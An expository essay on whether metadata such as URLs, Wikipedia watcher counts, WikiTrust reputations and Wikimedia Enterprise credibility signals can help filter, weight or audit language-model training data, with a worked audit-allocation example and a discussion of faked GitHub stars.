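The simplest real label is a page's web address, which crawlers already record. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes training a model with the address in front of each document. The address helps the model distinguish a joke about Apple's Tim Cook from a biography or a financial report. Near the end of training, the researchers leave the addresses out so the finished model can work without them.

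Showing a model the URLs of its training documents can make training more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with URLs did as well on tests after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Adding labels for a document's topic and format, or a score for its educational quality, did not noticeably speed up training.

That is discouraging for watcher counts, which are more like a quality score than an address. Addresses seem to help mainly by showing which documents come from the same source, a conclusion *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* draws from a test that replaced the addresses with codes. If so, the model can learn what each source is like from the documents themselves. But a watcher count might still add something, because a label that treats Wikipedia as one source can't separate the article on Donald Trump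 from the one on Clark.

Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested them on artificial languages with known rules. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. With longer prompts they caught up, and they did better on downstream tasks. Many people ask chatbots short questions with no source attached, which is closer to the short-prompt case.

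None of these studies measured whether labels stop a model from repeating errors. To find out, a researcher could train one model with the number of recent editors in front of each Wikipedia article and another with the same numbers shuffled among the articles. If the counts help, the first model should repeat fewer known false statements than the second. The second model gets shuffled numbers rather than none because even a meaningless label might change how a model learns.

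### Trust in text that survives

Wikipedia's edit histories are better evidence of how closely text is watched than votes or stars, which show that somebody liked it. An editor who changes one sentence and leaves the next has at least had a chance to correct the second one. WikiTrust, a system developed at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in the 2000s, used these histories to calculate how much to trust each word of an article.

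It starts with the reputation of authors, which rises when their changes last and falls when others soon undo them. De Alfaro, Pye and Adler, in *Detecting Wikipedia vandalism using WikiTrust*, give the rule for judging a change. Let rᵢ be the page before the change, rⱼ the page after it and rₖ a later version. Let d be the distance between two versions, meaning how much editing it takes to turn one into the other. The change was good if

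d(rᵢ, rₖ) > d(rⱼ, rₖ)

A good change brings the page closer to its later form. Suppose an editor adds 20 words and somebody later deletes five of them. The page was 15 words away from its later form before the edit and five words away after it, so the change was good. If somebody deletes all 20 words, the distances are 0 and 20, and the change was bad.

*A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* tested the reputations on the whole Italian and French editions, with almost 5.6 million revisions of about 690,000 pages. Changes by low-reputation authors were significantly more likely than average to be of poor quality.

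*Assigning Trust to Wikipedia Content* (Adler, Benterou and colleagues, 2007) combined these reputations with each article's history to score its text. A passage gains trust when several authors with high reputations revise the page and leave the passage in place. This is closer to counting independent watchers than the page's edit count is, because one devoted person can't supply all the approval. Vandals also can't lower a passage's score by deleting it and putting it back.

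Text with a low trust score was significantly more likely to be edited later, so the score is a good predictor of what editors will do. *A Wikipedia Literature Review* (2011) points out that the score measures how much the crowd believes a passage, which can differ from how accurate the passage is.

CITRIS's *Author Reputation and Text Trust in Wikipedia* suggests taking the most recent version of each page that has no low-trust text, instead of copying every page as it stands on one day. This would suit training data because the snapshot would omit most fresh vandalism, including false edits timed to coincide with the copy.

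WikiTrust would not have omitted Clark's false date, because each reputable editor who worked on the article and left the date alone would have raised its score. After almost 13 years, the false date would probably have looked as trustworthy as the true date elsewhere in the article. WikiTrust is therefore best at removing new errors, while most of the errors in a snapshot are likely to be old. On pages that hardly anyone edits, true and false statements would both keep low scores, so the score couldn't separate them.

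Edit histories may still be useful when combined with other evidence. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *HOAXPEDIA*, compared 311 hoax articles with similar genuine ones and found that a program could identify the hoaxes better from their edit histories than from their text. Developers wouldn't need to reconstruct the histories themselves, since the *TokTrack* dataset (2017) traces the origin and later changes of every word in the English Wikipedia.

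### Signals that Wikimedia supplies

Wikimedia Enterprise, a service for companies that use Wikipedia's content on a large scale, delivers articles with what it calls credibility signals. These are some of the signals its *API Data Dictionary* defines.

| Signal | What it gives |
|---|---|
| Watcher count | How many editors are watching the page |
| Revert risk | The estimated chance that editors will undo the latest change |
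| Reference need | The share of uncited sentences that need a citation |
| Maintenance tags | How many requests for citations, clarification or updates the article contains, and how many complaints of bias |
| Editor | How long the latest editor has been active, how many edits they have made and what special rights they have |

A developer could use several of these without setting a minimum number of watchers. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests waiting for the next version of an article when the latest change has a high revert risk. It also describes a marker that keeps articles less than 90 days old out of search engines until someone has patrolled them. Excluding articles with this marker would keep many new hoaxes out of a training corpus.

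The signals measure different things and can seem to conflict. In a sample record that Wikimedia Enterprise published for the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics, 527 editors were watching the page, but the latest change had a 72 percent revert risk. In that change, an editor with 1,632 edits had tried to simplify one table cell. The watcher count gives some indication of how soon somebody would correct a mistake on the page, while the revert risk applies only to that change.

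The watcher count may be missing where developers need it most. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reduce watchlist_count threshold* confirms that the public data give no exact figure below 30. The *API Data Dictionary* uses 12 as its example, but that doesn't prove that customers receive such low counts. A newer, experimental format that divides articles into sections omits the count.

In *Indicate number of users watching an article*, the original request for watcher counts, chris.mckenna proposed showing the counts only to trusted users. Wikimedia could treat developers as trusted users and give them the low counts under a contract that forbids publishing them. A leak would still help vandals, so supplying only broad bands, such as 0, 1 to 4 and 5 to 29, might be safer.

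Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* warns that the signals are not filters, rankings or judgements about edits. Wikimedia encourages developers to repeat Wikipedia several times in their training data, as EleutherAI, a research group, did in The Pile. Repeating the whole site gives a neglected article the same extra weight as a closely watched one. A developer with the signals could repeat only articles that passed some further check.

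Other websites rarely offer such detailed information. Wikimedia's *WikiSignals.org* describes a tool that gives the traffic, age and available reliability ratings of more than 70,000 websites. These measures apply to a whole site, so they are more useful for spotting a propaganda network than for finding one neglected page on a good site.

### Dividing 1,000 checks

Counting watchers can also help a developer decide which documents people should check. Suppose the developer sorts a corpus into three groups by how many distinct editors each document has had recently, and can check 1,000 documents against outside sources. The error rates below are assumptions, and a document counts as faulty if it has at least one serious error.

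| Group | Share of documents | Faulty documents in the group | Share of all faulty documents | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most watched | 60% | 1% | 18% | 387 |
| Middle | 30% | 4% | 36% | 381 |
| Least watched | 10% | 15% | 45% | 232 |

Overall, 3.3 percent of the documents are faulty, and the smallest group contains 45 percent of them. The last column comes from a standard rule in survey statistics, which gives each group a number of checks in proportion to

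W × √(p(1−p))

Here W is the group's share of the documents and p is its expected error rate. The square root measures how much the results vary within the group. If nearly every document is sound, a few checks are enough to establish that, but a group with a mixture of sound and faulty documents needs more. For the least-watched group, the formula gives 0.1 × √(0.15 × 0.85), or 0.036. The values for the three groups add up to 0.154, so this group gets 23.2 percent of the checks.

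The rule gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate, but the improvement is modest. The standard error would be 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.55 if the developer divided the checks in proportion to group size. With proportional division, the developer would need about 1,270 checks to get the same precision.

If the assumptions are wrong, the developer loses little precision. If watchers made no difference and every group had an error rate of 3.3 percent, the standard error would be 0.62 points instead of about 0.57. The developer could also compare the three groups' error rates to test whether the number of watchers predicts errors in that corpus. With this many checks, the difference between error rates of 1 and 15 percent would be unmistakable.

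A developer who mainly wants to find and fix errors should divide the checks differently. The rule would find about 54 faulty documents on average, and dividing the checks in proportion would find 33. Using all 1,000 checks on the least-watched group would find about 150, but would give no information about the other two. A sensible compromise is to use the rule for a first round and then concentrate on whichever group turns out worst.

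Obscure documents may also take longer to check. If each document in the least-watched group takes four times as long as one in the other groups, the standard adjustment divides that group's figure by two, the square root of four. The group's share of the checks then falls from 23 to 13 percent.

### The checkers' own mistakes

So far, the example assumes that the checkers are always right. Suppose instead that they notice 75 percent of faulty documents and wrongly flag 2 percent of sound ones. They would flag about three faulty documents and eight sound ones among the 387 from the most-watched group, and about 26 faulty and four sound among the 232 from the least-watched group. Without a second check, the most-watched group would seem to have an error rate of 2.7 percent, almost three times its true rate. The least-watched group would seem to have an error rate of 13 percent, which is below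 its true rate.

The developer can correct for this by first testing the checkers on documents whose status is known. Stanford SNAP's *Wikipedia hoaxes* offers 64 hoax articles and 64 genuine ones that resemble them. If the checkers are AI models, their training data may have identified these articles as hoaxes, which would make the checkers look better than they are. Detecting an invented article is also different from detecting one wrong date in a true article, so the developer would need to plant some errors too, in a private copy where they mislead nobody. If two people checked some of the same documents using different sources, the developer could use capture–recapture to estimate how many errors both missed.

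The developer should group copies of the same document before checking any of them. If 100 websites copied one article, its errors would appear in 100 documents, and checking several of them would waste effort. The developer should instead check one copy and apply any correction to the whole group.

### Checking what people ask about

An error does more harm if many people ask about the topic. One simple way to rank topics is to multiply the number of questions about each by its expected error rate.

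| Topic | Questions a month | Expected error rate | Questions at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous singer | 50,000 | 1% | 500 |
| A rarely prescribed drug | 10,000 | 15% | 1,500 |
| A small village | 20 | 15% | 3 |

The drug comes first, although it has only a fifth as many questions as the singer. Ranking by watchers alone would tie the village with the drug, and ranking by questions alone would put the singer first. The drug is a case of underproduction, since its importance to users is much greater than the care its pages receive. The numbers are invented. A real ranking should also account for the damage a wrong answer would do, which would put the drug further ahead.

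Developers who run chatbots already have their users' questions, though they would need to count them by topic without exposing what individual users asked. The count would miss people who have stopped asking about a subject because the answers were bad, so some of the documents checked should still be chosen at random.

Once a checker finds an error, the developer should record the correction in the same document, because the EU's separate corrections never reached the legal dataset that needed them. A useful record would give the wrong passage, the right wording, its source and the date of the check. Dates and labels helped models choose the right version when they were given both, but models may not learn the right version from such a record in training. Replacing the false passage is simpler for training and probably safer.

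The developer should also store the revision ID that Wikimedia supplies with every Wikipedia article. Before training the next model, a program could compare the stored version with the current one and list the statements that editors have changed. This would use corrections that volunteers have already made. Some changes will introduce errors, so the corrections that have survived longest deserve the most confidence, subject to the same reservations as WikiTrust.

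### Bought stars and faked watchers

A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to inflate it. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that starred at least ten of the same projects, each of which received at least 25 of the group's stars within 30 days.

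The search found 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that had probably run campaigns to get them. Some genuine users may have matched the patterns by chance, but GitHub had deleted 90 percent of these projects, compared with 5 percent of a random sample. Most seem to have been malicious programs disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. At the peak in July 2024, about 17 percent of the projects that received at least 50 stars that month had run such a campaign.

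Sellers usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100, and one batch of 50 would have met PolyCoder's minimum. One malicious project that the researchers describe had 111 stars, enough to pass The Pile's filter as well, and at least 109 of them were probably fake. The five-star minimum in the SantaCoder test would be even easier to reach, and the search for fake stars would have missed a project that bought only five, because it ignored projects with fewer than 50 suspected fakes.

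A developer has reasonable defences against fake stars, which made up no more than about 1 percent of all stars in any month. Excluding very young projects would avoid most of those with campaigns, because 84 percent of them were active for less than ten days. The accounts behind the campaigns also rarely reported bugs or proposed changes, which take more work to fake than a star.

But a patient attacker can fake those too. Jia Tan did useful work on XZ Utils for more than two years before adding the backdoor. Wikipedia's watcher counts would be much easier to inflate, because adding a page to a watchlist takes one click and nobody else can see who has done it. If developers announced that they favoured pages with many watchers, people with something to promote would soon inflate the counts.

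WikiTrust is harder to cheat, since an account gains reputation only by making changes that other people keep. It would still have given high reputations to the administrators who controlled the Croatian Wikipedia, because their changes lasted. A developer can limit the damage by using such scores only to decide what to check. An inflated score would then lead to fewer checks of a page, but it wouldn't train a model to treat the page as reliable.

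### The cost to rare knowledge

The most serious objection to giving little-watched text less weight is that it is often the only text available on a topic. In the audit example, removing the least-watched group would eliminate 45 percent of the faulty documents. It would also discard sound documents making up 8.5 percent of the corpus, nearly six for every faulty one removed.

Halving the group's weight instead of removing it would lower the overall share of faulty text from 3.3 to 2.7 percent. But on subjects that only these documents cover, 15 percent of them would still be faulty, and the model would train on half as much text. Since models already recall rare facts poorly, their answers on these subjects would probably get worse.

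Weighting makes more sense between documents that cover the same fact. Suppose one well-watched page gives a woman's true year of birth and three neglected pages give the same wrong year. With equal weights, the true year makes up a quarter of the mentions. Counting the well-watched page five times raises that share to 63 percent. No subject disappears, because the weights only matter where documents disagree. This works only if the well-watched page is right, and a program would first have to recognise that the four pages are about the same woman.

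A fixed minimum number of watchers would affect minority languages most. A Wikipedia edition with a dozen regular editors could hardly have 30 active watchers on any page, so requiring that many would remove the whole edition. Ranking pages only against others in the same language and keeping the better-watched half would avoid this, but it would also keep half of even the worst edition.

A few fluent readers could solve this more cheaply than any formula. The American teenager wrote at least a third of the Scots Wikipedia, so a Scots speaker who read ten random articles would have had at least a 98 percent chance of seeing one of the teenager's. Paying one speaker of each small language for a day would cost a developer with billions of documents almost nothing.

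Specialist texts raise a similar problem, since they may have few watchers who are very good at noticing errors. If watchers notice errors independently, two experts who each notice 80 percent miss 4 percent between them, while ten casual readers who each notice 5 percent miss 60 percent. It would take 63 such readers to match the two experts. A simple count would rank the ten readers above the experts.

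Experts could count for more than other watchers, but somebody has to identify them. WikiTrust gives each author a single reputation across all subjects, so someone whose edits about football always last would also look like a good judge of organic chemistry. Separate reputations for each subject would help, although each would be based on less evidence. If a text has been through a specialist process, such as peer review or a computer-checked proof, a developer could record that directly, though it is still worth checking whether anyone has since withdrawn the text.

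### What developers disclose

Most public information concerns older or openly developed models. OpenAI described GPT-2's vote filter, and the star filters of The Pile and PolyCoder are also public. Ben Allal and colleagues published an experiment with evidence against a filter others were using. They also complained that developers of code models generally revealed little about their data, partly for commercial reasons and partly because the law on sharing it was unclear.

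Wikimedia Enterprise has announced partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. These companies can get credibility signals with their articles, but the partnerships don't show that any of them uses the signals in training. Some may want the data only to answer questions about current events. No leading developer appears to have said that it weights or audits training data by number of watchers, or to have published error rates for closely watched and neglected text.

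Developers could disclose much of this without releasing their data. A developer could state the date of its Wikipedia snapshot, how many times it repeated the text, whether it applies later corrections, and what an audit like the one above found in each group. Outsiders could then look up what Wikipedia's editors have corrected since that date and test whether the model still repeats the old errors.
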